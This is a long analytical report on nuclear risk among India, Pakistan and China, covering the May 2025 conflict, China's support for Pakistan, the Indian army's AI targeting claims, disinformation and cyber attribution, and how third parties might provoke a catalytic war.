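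There is less doubt that India keeps the nuclear weapons on its submarines assembled. India's World argues that a submarine would be of little use as a deterrent if it had to surface or return to port in a crisis to assemble its weapons. India announced its first deterrence patrol in November 2018. It now has three ballistic missile submarines in service and expects a fourth in 2027. The newest of the three has eight missile tubes, twice as many as each of the others.

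China has also moved in this direction. Kristensen and Korda report American assessments that it may put warheads on the missiles of a few mobile battalions during peacetime exercises, and that a submarine on near-continuous patrol may also carry warheads. Pakistan is still testing its sea-based weapons.

Kristensen and Korda estimate that in January 2026 at most 46 of the three countries' 980 warheads, or only about 5 per cent, were with operational forces.

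A country has little reason to hurry to fire a missile on a hidden submarine, even if the missile is ready, because an attack on land would not destroy it. But if the ready missile is in a canister on land, the country may lose it by waiting. If India attaches warheads to many of its land-based missiles, Pakistan will have to plan for a faster attack, and it has no way to tell which canisters are armed.

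## The India–Pakistan conflict of May 2025 and China's part in it

For four days in May 2025, after a militant attack set off a crisis, India and Pakistan attacked each other with missiles, drones and artillery. *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* (Kimball and Liang, 2025) calls it the worst direct violence between them since the Kargil War of 1999. China had armed Pakistan and gave it technical help during the fighting, which the United States helped to stop.

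The conflict was catalytic only in the broad sense that militants started it. Nobody has shown that they or any government wanted a nuclear war. AI helped the Indian army find targets and may have sped up the fighting, but no public evidence shows that it changed any decision by either government.

### From Pahalgam to the ceasefire

Christopher Clary, a political scientist at the University at Albany, reconstructed the sequence of events in the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025). He calls his chronology tentative because both governments made claims without giving evidence. The table follows his account, with all times in Indian Standard Time.

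| When | What happened | Effect on the stakes |
|---|---|---|
| 22 April | Gunmen kill 26 civilians near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir | Raised: most observers expect India to retaliate |
| 23–24 April | India suspends the treaty on sharing the Indus rivers; Pakistan says diverting the water would be an act of war | Raised |
| 7 May, after midnight | India strikes nine sites it links to militants; Pakistan apparently shoots down several Indian aircraft | Raised, though India avoids military targets |
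| 7–9 May | Pakistan sends waves of drones; India attacks air-defence radars, including one at Lahore | Raised in steps |
| 9 May, about 9:30 pm | The US vice-president, J.D. Vance, warns India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, of a dramatic escalation | An attempt to lower them |
| 10 May, before dawn | Pakistan fires short-range ballistic missiles; India strikes at least eleven sites, including Nur Khan air base near Islamabad | Raised to their highest point |
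| 10 May, 8 am | News breaks that Pakistan's prime minister has called a meeting of the body that oversees nuclear weapons | Raised: the most open nuclear signal |
| 10 May, 11 am | Pakistan's defence minister denies that there is any such meeting | Lowered |
| 10 May, 3:30 pm | The two armies' directors of military operations agree a ceasefire by telephone | Lowered |

The conflict was the first in which India fired cruise missiles at Pakistan and Pakistan fired conventionally armed ballistic missiles at India. India's strikes in Punjab reached deeper into Pakistan than any since the 1971 war. But fewer than 200 people died, more than 50 of them near the Line of Control that divides Kashmir, and neither side's crewed aircraft seem to have entered the other's airspace.

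The order of events on the last night is still in dispute. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told Reuters, in a report carried by BusinessWorld, that the attack on Nur Khan "left us with no option but to retaliate". But Indian officials say that missile attacks on their air bases began after 1:40 am, more than an hour before the explosions at Nur Khan. At about 2:15 am, Pakistan's military spokesman announced that India had fired six missiles, all of which had landed in India. Clary found no evidence for this and suggests that Pakistan may have wanted a pretext for its own launches, or may have misread signs of a coming Indian attack. If Pakistan misread the signs, a false warning that nobody forged may have helped bring about the most dangerous night of the conflict.

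### Nuclear signals

India and Pakistan made fewer open nuclear threats than in many of their earlier crises. The clearest nuclear signal was an announcement that Pakistan's National Command Authority would meet. Three hours later the defence minister, Khawaja Asif, who had believed the forged Israeli threat of 2016, contradicted it. By then the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, had spoken by phone to Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir, and Pakistan had apparently agreed to seek a ceasefire. Clary thinks the announcement may have prompted the call.

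India may have sent a stronger signal than it meant to by striking Nur Khan air base, which is just over a mile from the Strategic Plans Division, the body responsible for Pakistan's warheads. An Indian officer said the target was an operations command centre on the base, but Pakistan could have taken the strike for the start of an attack on its nuclear command. Indian media later reported intercepted messages suggesting that Pakistan feared this. Clary judges that India's action was well short of an attack on Pakistan's nuclear command, but that nobody outside Pakistan knows how its leaders interpreted the strike.

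The conflict was also a test of whether using a dual-capable missile would cause panic. India used the BrahMos, the type of missile it had apparently fired into Pakistan by accident in 2022, yet Pakistan did not respond as if the missiles might be nuclear. The context must have helped, since a nuclear attack would have been a wildly disproportionate reply to a shooting in Kashmir. Context would help less if the war had gone on for weeks and one side was losing.

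### The militants who triggered it

After each of the last three large attacks on Indians in Kashmir, India used more force than the time before. When gunmen killed 19 soldiers at Uri in 2016, it sent raiders across the Line of Control. After the Pulwama bombing of 2019, it bombed one site inside Pakistan. In 2025 it struck nine sites and then Pakistan's air bases. India waited 11 days before responding in 2016, 12 in 2019 and 15 in 2025, so it had enough time to find out who was responsible.

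India blamed Pakistan for the Pahalgam attack, and Pakistan denied any part in it. India published little evidence connecting Pakistan with the Resistance Front, the group India held responsible, and the gunmen were still at large when Clary wrote in late May. Most foreign governments accepted India's conclusion anyway because of Pakistan's long record of supporting such groups.

The militants were a third party in the broad sense if they acted without orders from Pakistani officers, even if they had Pakistani support. If Pakistani officers ordered the attack, the militants were acting for one of the rivals, and the conflict had only two sides when it began.

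The gunmen's aim is equally unclear. Witnesses said they picked out Hindu men to kill. Modi told parliament the attack was a calculated attempt to stir up unrest between religious communities, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *PM addresses the Lok Sabha during a special discussion on Operation Sindoor*. (Operation Sindoor is India's name for its strikes.) A group with that aim does not need a war with Pakistan, though anyone who remembered India's strikes in 2016 and 2019 would have known that more might follow. Modi is not a neutral source, but even his account does not describe a plot to start a nuclear war.

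India's response may have made it easier for militants Pakistan does not control to start a war. India hit Muridke and Bahawalpur, two cities in Pakistan's Punjabi heartland that most people had thought too sensitive to attack, to show that terrorism in Kashmir could bring retaliation anywhere in Pakistan. On 12 May, Modi said India would no longer distinguish between terrorists and the governments that sponsor them. This gives Pakistan a good reason to restrain the militants it controls, but a group outside its control that wants a war now knows that one sufficiently shocking attack could start one. Better attribution, with or without AI, would do little to reduce this risk unless it could establish who ordered the attack and India was prepared to wait for the answer.

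### China's weapons

China supplied about 82 per cent of Pakistan's arms imports from 2019 to 2023, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Security and Foreign Affairs (Year in Review)* (2025), a chapter of its annual report to the US Congress. Three modern Chinese weapons were used in combat for the first time during the conflict: the J-10 fighter, the PL-15 air-to-air missile and the HQ-9 air-defence system. Harvard's Belfer Center describes the conflict as the first significant contest between high-end Chinese and Western military hardware.

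According to The Star's *China leveraged India-Pakistan conflict to test military edge* (2025), Dar told Pakistan's parliament that J-10Cs had shot down three French-built Rafales. Pakistan claimed to have shot down six aircraft in all. Clary found evidence for up to four losses, not all of them Rafales. A retired Indian general thought the HQ-9 was more likely than the PL-15 to have caused any losses.

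It is hard to tell whether Pakistan would have behaved differently without these Chinese weapons. It could have stopped after shooting down Indian aircraft on 7 May, but it launched drones that night, apparently because its leaders thought the losses alone would not deter India from attacking again. The weapons may have given them the confidence to continue. But Pakistan also retaliated and shot down an Indian jet in 2019, two years before it bought the J-10. The success of 7 May could equally have made it easier to stop, by giving Pakistan's leaders a victory to show the public.

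### China's live intelligence

The more serious accusation came from Lieutenant General Rahul Singh, the deputy chief of India's army staff. On 4 July 2025, he told an industry conference in New Delhi that India had faced three adversaries on one border, with Pakistan in front and China "providing all possible support", as The Wire reports. The third was Turkey, which had supplied drones. He said that China was giving Pakistan live updates on India's "important vectors", apparently meaning its missiles and other means of attack, even while the Indian and Pakistani directors of military operations were talking (quoted in Swarajya's *'One Border, Three Adversaries'* (2025)).

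Pakistan denied the accusation, and China neither confirmed nor denied it. Singh's superior, India's Chief of Defence Staff, was more cautious, saying that the extent of Chinese state support was "very difficult to define". Kakar (2025), in *More Muscle Needed to Tackle Multiple Threats*, dismisses this remark as damage control. Ayesha Shaikh, writing for a Pakistani think tank, argues that American and Indian accounts exaggerate China's role to belittle Pakistan's victory, and that selling weapons to an army doesn't earn a country credit for that army's strategy. Her argument about strategy is reasonable, but providing live information on Indian missiles would go far beyond selling weapons.

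According to the Deccan Herald's *China used India-Pak conflict as live lab*, Singh also accused China of using the conflict as a "live lab" and of following an old stratagem, killing an enemy with a borrowed knife. This stratagem is close to catalytic war in the strict sense. To have followed it in May 2025, China would have had to encourage the Pahalgam attack or push Pakistan into retaliating, but Singh's evidence concerns help with a fight that was already under way. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which is usually critical of China, says the term "proxy war" may overstate China's role as an instigator. It thinks China took advantage of the conflict to test and advertise its weapons.

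On 7 May 2026, Chinese state television broadcast interviews with engineers from the Chengdu institute that designs the J-10, who said they had given Pakistan's air force on-site technical support during the fighting. Choi and Zhang's *China confirms it helped Pakistan's air force during war with India* describes this as China's first confirmation of such support. India's foreign ministry replied that countries which consider themselves responsible should reflect on how such support affected their reputation, according to The Wire's *On China's On-Site Support to Pakistan in Op Sindoor*. The interviews confirm that Chinese technicians helped keep the aircraft working, but not that China passed on live intelligence. If it did, it is not publicly known whether AI helped produce that intelligence.

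The engineers' presence also risked drawing China into the conflict. India struck at least eleven sites in one night, most of them air bases. If an Indian missile had killed Chinese engineers at one of these sites, China would have come under pressure to respond, and India might have faced a second nuclear power that it had not meant to fight.

### The United States and the disputed ceasefire

On 8 May, Vance said the conflict was "fundamentally none of our business". The next day he telephoned Modi. CNN reported that American officials had received alarming intelligence that morning, but did not say what it was. The intelligence cannot have been the news about the National Command Authority, which came later. Clary raises the possibility that the Americans noticed a change in the readiness of Pakistan's nuclear weapons.

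In some earlier crises, Pakistan seems to have moved its nuclear weapons partly so that Washington would notice. Narang calls this a "catalytic posture", in which a weaker state uses its arsenal to draw in a patron. If Pakistan did send this signal again in 2025, it worked, and the United States intervened to end the fighting. Such signals are dangerous because Indian satellites might detect the same movements and Indian officers might interpret them as preparations for a launch.

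The American role in the ceasefire is disputed. President Trump announced the ceasefire before either government did and said that the United States had mediated it. He later claimed to have forced it by threatening 350 per cent tariffs, a claim he had made more than 60 times, according to India Seatrade News. India denies that trade played any part and says the leaders' telephone conversation that Trump describes never happened. It says the two armies agreed the ceasefire between themselves. Pakistan's director of military operations first called his Indian counterpart at 9:15 am on 10 May, and they spoke at 1:15 pm and again at 3:30 pm.

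The American and Indian accounts of the ceasefire conflict less than the politicians suggest. Rubio spoke to both sides on the morning of the ceasefire, and an Indian journalist close to Modi's government reported that he passed on Pakistan's willingness to stop. India then insisted that Pakistan make the offer through the military hotline. Since 1972, India has wanted to settle its disputes with Pakistan without outsiders, so it had reason to play down the American role even if that role was large. Clary concludes that the United States played a major part, especially in the final hours.

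Pakistan's officer waited four hours for his Indian counterpart to take his call. India says its general was in meetings, but Clary suspects that the Indian government was deciding what the general should say. The delay did no apparent harm, but if a third party had staged an attack during those hours, Pakistan could not have used that line to ask the general whether India was responsible.

### What India's 94 per cent measures

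On 6 October 2025, Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni, who had run the Indian army's information systems during the conflict, described how the army had used AI. He said the system was more than 94 per cent accurate "in locating and enabling targeting", according to The Tribune's *AI enables 94 per cent accuracy in targeting enemy assets*. Some headlines misreported this as 94 per cent accuracy in hitting targets.

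The software combined live feeds from drones, radars, satellites and other sensors on a single screen for the commander. It also used 26 years of data to predict where a gun or missile unit would be located on the border, according to Sahni, who is quoted in The Defense Post's *AI Gives India 94% Precision Edge in Operation Sindoor*. In ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India's first AI-enabled operation*, he said that this shortened the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, and that a human stayed in the loop. He expected the army to have its own large language model working within six months.

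The figure is hard to interpret because the press reports do not give the number of predictions, how close a prediction had to be to count as correct, who checked the results, or a baseline for comparison. If Pakistani gunners usually return to the same positions, predictions based only on old maps of those positions might have been nearly as accurate.

Nobody claims that the system tracked nuclear missiles. But if Pakistan had 50 mobile launchers and the software had a 94 per cent chance of finding each one, independently of the others, it would miss three on average. The chance of finding all 50 would be 0.94 to the power of 50, or about 5 per cent. Three surviving nuclear missiles could destroy three cities. In a crisis, launchers would also move to places where nobody had seen them before, and 26 years of data would help least there. Pakistan's leaders, who already fear a disarming strike,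 might still find the 94 per cent claim alarming.

The system probably mattered most in the artillery fighting along the Line of Control. The crisis peaked with the Indian air force's strikes on Pakistani air bases, which are fixed targets. India needed good missiles and weakened air defences to hit Nur Khan, but it did not need software to locate the base.

Less is known about AI on the Pakistani side. Pakistan's air force attributed its success on 7 May to its understanding of the "electromagnetic operational environment" and to better awareness of where aircraft were. Some outside experts think it had linked radars on the ground and in the air more closely to its fighters, which does not require machine learning. APLN's *AI is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia*, a commentary by the analyst Sahar Khan, reports that the air force completed an exercise called "Golden Eagle" in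 February 2026, in which it practised AI-enabled operations with crewed and uncrewed aircraft flying together. Khan adds that neither India nor Pakistan has signalled support for letting software make nuclear decisions.

### Drones that Pakistan denied sending

On the night of 7 May, Pakistan appears to have launched drones at 15 places in northern and western India. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict* reports that the next wave targeted 36 locations. Many of the drones were cheap and simple, but according to Indian reports, armed and surveillance drones were concealed among them. Pakistan apparently used the drones to probe India's air defences and clutter its radar screens.

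India retaliated with Israeli-made drones, including the Harop, which can home in on radar signals. It said it was responding in the same domain and with the same intensity, but Pakistan's spokesman said India had "lost the plot". Pakistan's military had denied launching any drones and maintained that denial until the last night of the conflict, so the Indian drones over Lahore and Karachi seemed unprovoked to Pakistanis who believed it.

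This misunderstanding arose without a third party, but it shows how one could benefit. Pakistan had issued so many false denials that India would hardly have believed a true one if an outsider had launched drones. There is no sign that an outsider did, and a few more drones would have changed very little during a raid by several hundred. An outsider would achieve more with a single drone attack after a ceasefire, when each government is watching for the other to break it.

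### False pictures during and after the fighting

False reports spread widely during the conflict. Indian television channels announced the fall of Islamabad and an attack on Karachi, neither of which had happened. Several Indian news outlets also reported as real a deepfake in which Pakistan's military spokesman appeared to admit the loss of two jets. The video made India appear to be winning, so it gave neither government a reason to escalate.

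Social media users spread a potentially more damaging rumour that India had bombed a nuclear storage site in Pakistan's Kirana Hills and that radiation was leaking. At least one of the videos they shared dated from 2015, and India's air force denied the strike. Pakistan's military could easily check whether the hills had been bombed, so the rumour was unlikely to deceive the one government that might have retaliated. India or the United States would have found the rumour harder to check, and if either government had believed it, that government might have expected Pakistan to disperse its nuclear weapons.

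The best-known claim about AI and Chinese disinformation was partly wrong. In November 2025, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, citing French intelligence, reported that China had used fake accounts to spread AI and video-game images of wrecked aircraft to hurt sales of the Rafale and promote its own J-35. India's public broadcaster repeated the story in News On AIR's *US Panel Accuses China of Disinformation After Operation Sindoor* (2025). The commission's later *Errata to 2025 Annual Report* (2025) replaces the AI images with mislabelled photographs and video-game clips, and the J-35 with the J-10. It also changes the description of China's role from "initiated" to "participated in" and states that Chinese officials failed to persuade Indonesia to halt a purchase of Rafales.

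The campaign mostly followed the ceasefire and was aimed at foreign governments looking to buy fighter jets, so even in its original form, the finding would not have been evidence of catalytic war. One example cited in the correction does date from the fighting, a 7 May post by the state newspaper China Daily saying that at least three Indian jets had crashed in Kashmir. India's government called the post part of a coordinated propaganda campaign, although Reuters had reported the same number, citing local officials.

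### Compression or control

Khan sees the conflict as a warning that fighting could move faster than political leaders can respond. She argues that automated air defences and AI-assisted targeting may leave commanders only seconds to verify a threat, and that officers may trust the software too much. The events of May 2025 offer some support for her argument, since the two countries went from striking militant camps to striking air bases in three days, and the fighting alarmed an American government that had wanted to stay out.

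Clary thinks both governments kept their escalation within limits. They sometimes misjudged how the other side would see a step, but neither escalated much more than it intended. *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026), from the British research organisation BASIC, attributes the end of the conflict to "mutual confidence", meaning that each side trusts the other not to force it to choose between humiliation and nuclear war, because both fear nuclear war.

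The timing of the conflict supports Clary on AI. India's leaders took 15 days to launch the first strike. Pakistan's had most of a day before sending the first drones. About twelve and a half hours passed between the attack on Nur Khan and the ceasefire. Even if software saved an artillery commander ten minutes, the commander was carrying out decisions that ministers and generals had taken hours or days to make. Khan's commentary identifies no moment in May when a computer's output hurried a leader, and none has come to light elsewhere. Such a moment may have been kept secret, and the armies will use more AI next time. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that AI's military effects depend on how organisations absorb it, which usually takes years.

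The 2025 conflict stayed under control, but that is weaker evidence about the next crisis than it may seem. Clary himself warned after the ceasefire that the two sides should not conclude they can fight without a risk of nuclear war. The confidence that BASIC describes can also encourage risk-taking. If each government is sure that the other will stop short of nuclear weapons, it can strike harder with conventional ones. Strategists call this problem the stability–instability paradox. The Stimson Center's *Five Key Concepts to Understand the India-Pakistan Crisis* cites India's growing willingness to attack as an example.

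India and Pakistan also each remember the conflict as a victory. *One Year After Pahalgam* (Pervaiz, 2026) examines how these competing accounts could shape the next confrontation. On the first anniversary, Indian commanders told reporters that Pakistan had suffered heavy losses (The Statesman, *'We stepped back, but didn't blink'*). The same day, a Pakistani air force officer confirmed an initial arrangement to acquire the J-35AE, China's newest export fighter, according to the Asia Society's *PLA Watch #21* (2026). If each government believes that the other gave way in 2025, each may wait for the other to do so again.

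## China and India: linked rivalries and unequal AI

China and India fought a war in 1962 and still dispute a Himalayan border about 3,500 km long. Both pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, and a nuclear war between them seems less likely than one between India and Pakistan. But China's weapons lead India to build weapons that alarm Pakistan, and after any attack of unknown origin, India could suspect China as well as Pakistan.

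The three states also have very unequal resources for military AI. Some analysts argue that this inequality makes the weaker side in a rivalry quicker to panic, and so easier for a third party to provoke.

### From American interceptors to Pakistani missiles

In 2016 the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, held three meetings of former officials and scholars from the United States, China, India and Pakistan. They included the general who had run Pakistan's Strategic Plans Division for over 15 years and a former head of India's Strategic Forces Command. Einhorn and Sidhu (2017), in *The Strategic Chain*, report the group's view that a new weapon at one end of the chain can lead to a new weapon at the other. Missile defence is the standard example:

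1. The United States deploys interceptors against long-range missiles. Washington does not believe they threaten China's deterrent, but China fears they could stop the few missiles that survived an American first strike.
2. China puts several warheads on some of its missiles, each able to hit a different target, so that more will get through. It also builds more launchers. Kristensen and Korda estimate that by January 2026 it had more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States.
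3. India builds missiles that can reach more of China and develops multiple warheads of its own. It first tested them on its Agni-V missile in March 2024.
4. Pakistan, which sees India's forces as a threat to its own, develops missiles that can penetrate Indian defences, including the multiple-warhead Ababeel.

India and Pakistan were both still working on multiple warheads in 2025, according to The Tribune's *India, Pakistan developing new nuclear weapon delivery systems* (2026).

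However, the dates do not fit a simple chain. Pakistan first tested the Ababeel in January 2017, seven years before India tested multiple warheads. Pakistan said it was responding to missile defences in the region, meaning India's, which India had built partly to counter Pakistani missiles. Each government also has motives unrelated to the chain. The Chinese scholar Zhao Tong, whose paper Einhorn and Sidhu summarise, says China sometimes develops a nuclear technology simply to master it.

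Influence also runs more strongly from China to India, and from India to Pakistan, than in the other direction. India has not answered Pakistan's short-range nuclear weapons with its own, and China has traditionally paid little attention to the nuclear competition between India and Pakistan.

Koblentz's 2014 Council on Foreign Relations report, *Strategic Stability in the Second Nuclear Age*, warns that a change in one state's nuclear policy can have a "cascading effect" on others. He calls the underlying problem a "security trilemma", in which what a state does to protect itself from one rival makes a third state feel less secure. This is harder to solve than a security dilemma between two states because, for example, India cannot reassure Pakistan by giving up a missile it needs against China. Menon (2022), in *The China–India–Pakistan Nuclear Trilemma and Accidental War*, applies the idea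 to Southern Asia. Sood (2025), in *Managing the China, India and Pakistan Nuclear Trilemma*, adds that Cold War arms control depended on parity and mutual vulnerability between two superpowers; China, India and Pakistan have never had parity.

The strategic chain operates over years and does not by itself start a crisis. It matters to catalytic war mainly because it makes forces readier to fire. Kristensen and Korda think China and India may have begun occasionally keeping some warheads on high alert. With warheads on alert, either country would have less time to find out what had happened if a third party provoked it.

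### Galwan and the Mumbai power cut

On 15 June 2020, Indian and Chinese soldiers fought with stones and clubs in the Galwan valley, high in the western Himalayas. Twenty Indian soldiers died, and China later acknowledged four deaths of its own. These were the first deaths in border fighting since 1975. Neither side fired a gun, in keeping with a 1996 agreement. Commentators worried that Pakistan might exploit the standoff, according to South Asian Voices, an online magazine on the region's security.

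On 12 October 2020, the power failed across much of Mumbai while tens of thousands of Chinese and Indian troops were still facing each other in the mountains. Trains stopped and hospitals switched to generators. At the end of February 2021, the American security firm Recorded Future reported that hackers it linked to China had targeted ten organisations in India's power sector, including four of the five regional centres that balance the grid. The New York Times suggested that the power cut might have been a Chinese warning, but Recorded Future said it could not substantiate a link between the hacking and the power cut.

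Indian officials then contradicted one another. The home minister of Maharashtra, the state that includes Mumbai, said on 1 March that his cyber police had found signs of possible sabotage. The next day India's power minister, R.K. Singh, blamed human error. He said hackers had attacked control centres elsewhere in India but had not caused the failure in Mumbai, and that the country had no evidence linking China or Pakistan to those attacks. China denied involvement.

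Both ministers had political reasons to prefer their own explanations. Rival parties ran the state and the national government, and sabotage would have reflected better on the state's grid operators than a mistake. The national government had just agreed with China to pull troops back from Pangong Lake, and accusing China could have upset that agreement.

The dispute conflated three questions: whether anyone had broken in, who had done it, and whether the break-in had caused the blackout. The public evidence was fairly good on the first, weaker on the second and poor on the third. Hackers may also enter a power network to spy or to prepare for a later war, without intending to damage it yet. A government that finds foreign malware after an accident could therefore blame a rival for an attack that never took place. That mistake would meet the first condition for a catalytic crisis, because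 one rival only needs to believe that someone has acted.

Technical clues can also mislead. Suppose, using invented figures, that Indian investigators initially see a 50 per cent chance that China carried out an intrusion, a 40 per cent chance that it was Pakistan and a 10 per cent chance that it was an outsider. They then find tools that Chinese hackers use three times as often as the other two do. If the outsider has not tried to imitate China, the chance that it was responsible falls to 5 per cent, and China's rises to 75. But if the outsider copies Chinese methods well enough to leave the same clues as often as China does, its chance rises to almost 14 per cent, while China's is still 68. The investigators will probably blame China in either case.

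AI could make it easier to imitate another hacking group, since it can reproduce that group's coding style and language, but there is no public evidence that AI was used in the 2020 intrusions.

India did not retaliate for the power cut. The public accusation came four and a half months later, when the border crisis was easing, and the government did not have to decide quickly.

### If India had suspected Pakistan

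Indian leaders might have found an accusation against Pakistan easier to believe and act on than one against China. In October 2020 the Indian and Pakistani armies were firing across the Line of Control almost daily, and India had bombed Pakistan the year before. The two armies recommitted to their ceasefire only on 25 February 2021, three days before Recorded Future's report. India had responded to 20 deaths in its conflict with China by sending troops, holding talks and banning Chinese mobile apps.

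Even so, a power cut would probably not have led to air strikes. India's strikes of 2016, 2019 and 2025 all followed attacks that killed many people. India would more likely have answered with a cyberattack of its own or with artillery fire in Kashmir.

The same power cut would have been much more dangerous on the night of 9–10 May 2025, because India and Pakistan were each already expecting the other's next attack. Social media users claimed that night that a Pakistani cyberattack had shut down 70 per cent of India's grid. India's government denied it, and Indians could see that their lights were on. If an unrelated fault had blacked out Delhi, the denial would have been much less convincing.

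China's partnership with Pakistan makes the problem worse. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Emerging Risks and Declining Norms in the Age of Technological Innovation* describes China, India and Pakistan as a triangle in which each tries to deter the other two, except that China and Pakistan cooperate. India must therefore consider whether China acted, Pakistan acted, or one helped the other. If it wrongly concluded that they had acted together, it might prepare for war on two fronts, and both neighbours would see those preparations.

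### How unequal the three states are

No government publishes a full account of its military AI, so any comparison has to combine figures that measure different things. The table uses SIPRI's estimates of total military spending for 2024. The estimate of China's AI spending comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (2021), and the count of Chinese satellites comes from the US Space Force (2025).

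| | China | India | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military spending, 2024 | $314 billion | $86 billion | $10 billion |
| Military AI spending per year | More than $1.6 billion | About $12 million for a defence AI agency; no overall figure | No figure |
| Satellites useful for ISR | More than 500 | Far fewer; the government approved 52 more in 2024 | A handful, mostly launched by China |
| Computing for military AI | No figure | No figure | No figure |
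| Examples of AI in use | Satellite image analysis; commercial language models for non-combat support | Targeting software in May 2025; missile production | Air force exercises with crewed and uncrewed aircraft |

The two AI budgets are not comparable because China's figure covers a wide range of equipment, while India's is a fund for one agency and excludes the army, navy and air force's own spending. The satellite figures are better evidence of a gap, because observers can track satellites and a state needs many of them to watch the same place repeatedly.

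*AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman 2026) gives the most detailed public survey of the weapons. In 2022, China equipped its Jilin-1 observation satellite with AI that reportedly identified small objects with 95 per cent precision. The same year, a Chinese satellite using AI tracked an American aircraft carrier. India uses AI to streamline production of its missiles, including the nuclear-capable Agni. Its French-built Rafale fighters can carry a Thales processor that handles aerial images up to 100 times faster than earlier models.

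Many of Saalman's other entries describe what AI could do for a weapon, without evidence that anyone has installed it. For example, she infers from France's upgrades to its own Mirages that India's older Mirage aircraft may contain some AI. The survey does not cover Pakistan, and SIPRI calls Indian and Pakistani progress in AI and military space "underexplored". Pakistan's capabilities matter a great deal to the argument about inequality, because it is the weakest of the three countries and the most afraid of a disarming strike.

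### Four pathways and three channels

The Indian nuclear analyst Manpreet Sethi sets out that argument in general terms. Sethi (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability*, describes four pathways by which AI could undermine deterrence:

- **Survivability.** AI may help an enemy find missiles and submarines and aim at them, so a state fears losing its second-strike capability.
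- **Command systems.** Intruders may steal nuclear secrets, break encryption or send false messages. Sethi includes deepfakes and code-breaking by quantum computers here, though quantum computing is a separate technology from AI.
- **Decision time.** Faster analysis could give leaders more time to think, but it also speeds up the fighting and may leave them less.
- **Perceptions of victory.** A state may overestimate its rival's AI and adopt a riskier posture, or overestimate its own and attack.

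An outsider has an obvious role only in the second pathway. The other three concern two rivals, but they could lead a government to retaliate before it knew who had attacked. The fourth requires no working technology, as SIPRI's 2020 final report also argued.

In *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, published by the US Irregular Warfare Center, Nazir and Imtiaz (2026) identify three channels of risk. The first is disinformation, which they say does not need to convince leaders as long as it makes caution look weak. The second is software whose reasoning nobody can follow. The officer who dismissed the Soviet false alarm of 1983 knew his satellites could fail, but an official who receives only a probability from a neural network has little basis for overruling it. The third is "synthetic foresight", in which planners who repeatedly get first-strike recommendations from a simulation may come to regard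 a first strike as normal.

Nazir and Imtiaz's argument about opaque software is persuasive, but parts of their paper are unreliable. They credit China with AI for warship management and threat evaluation that Saalman lists under India. They also take India's claim of 94 per cent accuracy in locating targets to mean that one strike in 17 might go wrong. Neither they nor Sethi discusses a third party that tries to start a war.

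### How a third party could exploit the gap

The most familiar danger is that the stronger side finds the weaker side's missiles. China fears this from the United States, and Pakistan fears it from India. A 2018 report from Tsinghua University in Beijing, summarised by Saalman, argues that AI can create danger by weakening a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate, even if that ability survives. A frightened government may then feel it must choose between attacking too early and losing the war. An outsider could exploit this fear with a forged report that the stronger side had located the missiles and was about to strike. Actually finding the missiles would be much harder than tracking an aircraft carrier, because launchers are far smaller and can be hidden.

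Inequality may also prevent the weaker side from working out who attacked it. A state with few satellites, little data on past intrusions and a small cyber force has less evidence, and may blame its usual suspect, which for Pakistan is India. The Mumbai case only partly supports this. India had competent investigators, but the most detailed public evidence came from an American company, and Indian officials still disagreed afterwards. No public study compares how well the three countries attribute cyberattacks, so it is unknown whether Pakistan would do worse.

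The weaker side may instead rely on a patron's data and equipment. Indian officers say China gave Pakistan live intelligence in May 2025. India also depends on outside help. In October 2020, four months after the Galwan clash, it signed an agreement that gives it access to American maps and satellite data.

A patron could mislead its client without forging anything. It might send Pakistan genuine pictures of Indian launchers leaving their base and withhold pictures of them returning from an exercise. Software that detects fakes would find nothing wrong. If the patron also supplied the software that analysed the pictures, Pakistani officers would be even less likely to notice what was missing.

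Something similar happened in the Middle East in May 1967, when the Soviet Union told Egypt that Israel was massing troops on the Syrian border. Egypt's chief of staff went to Syria and found no sign of them, but Egypt continued to mobilise, and war broke out in June. Historians still disagree about whether Moscow knew the report was false. The case shows that a patron's false information can help start a war even after the client has checked it, although Egypt had other reasons to confront Israel.

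Neither China nor the United States is known to have done this in Southern Asia, and both have strong reasons not to. China borders India and Pakistan and would suffer from a nuclear war between them. A patron can also calm a crisis, for instance by withholding the data its client needs for an attack or by showing the client that the other side has not mobilised.

### The case that inequality does less harm

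China's history is good evidence against the idea that a weaker nuclear power will panic. For decades China had a small arsenal that might not have survived an American or Soviet attack. Chinese experts quoted by Einhorn and Sidhu call its approach "uncertain retaliation" because no attacker could be sure of destroying every missile, even though China could not guarantee that it would strike back. Throughout this period, China kept most of its warheads in storage and, as far as outsiders know, never came close to launching because of a false alarm.

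Sethi similarly argues that, however good its AI software, an attacker cannot be certain that a first strike would prevent retaliation, and that losing even one city would be terrible. The weaker side can increase that uncertainty by hiding and moving its missiles, and the Tsinghua report also suggests deceiving the attacker's detection systems. These measures are cheap compared with a fleet of satellites.

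However, a country that disperses its missiles to hide them in a crisis may appear to be preparing to fire them, and real movements make faked images of further movements more believable. Dispersed units are also harder for leaders to control. The safest course is to move missiles routinely in peacetime while their warheads stay in storage, but the warheads are then easier to find than the missiles.

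Inequality may also discourage the weaker side from starting a fight. India mainly aims to hold its existing military positions against China, and Pakistan did not open a second front in 2020. But Pakistan sent troops into Indian-held Kashmir in 1999, a year after its nuclear tests, and Indian officials accuse it of sponsoring militants in the belief that its nuclear weapons will deter a full-scale response. A state with weaker conventional forces may take more risks once it has nuclear weapons.

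Tellis (2022), in *Striking Asymmetries*, concludes that the nuclear programmes of China, India and Pakistan both complicate and mitigate their rivalries. The evidence on whether inequality makes rivalries more dangerous is also mixed. India's military spending is more than eight times Pakistan's, while China's is less than four times India's. It was the more unequal pair, India and Pakistan, that exchanged missiles in 2025, which fits the theory that inequality is dangerous. But India and Pakistan are also closer together, have militants who can set off a crisis, and lack the mutual no-first-use pledges of China and India. Two pairs are too few to show how much of the difference comes from inequality, let alone from AI.

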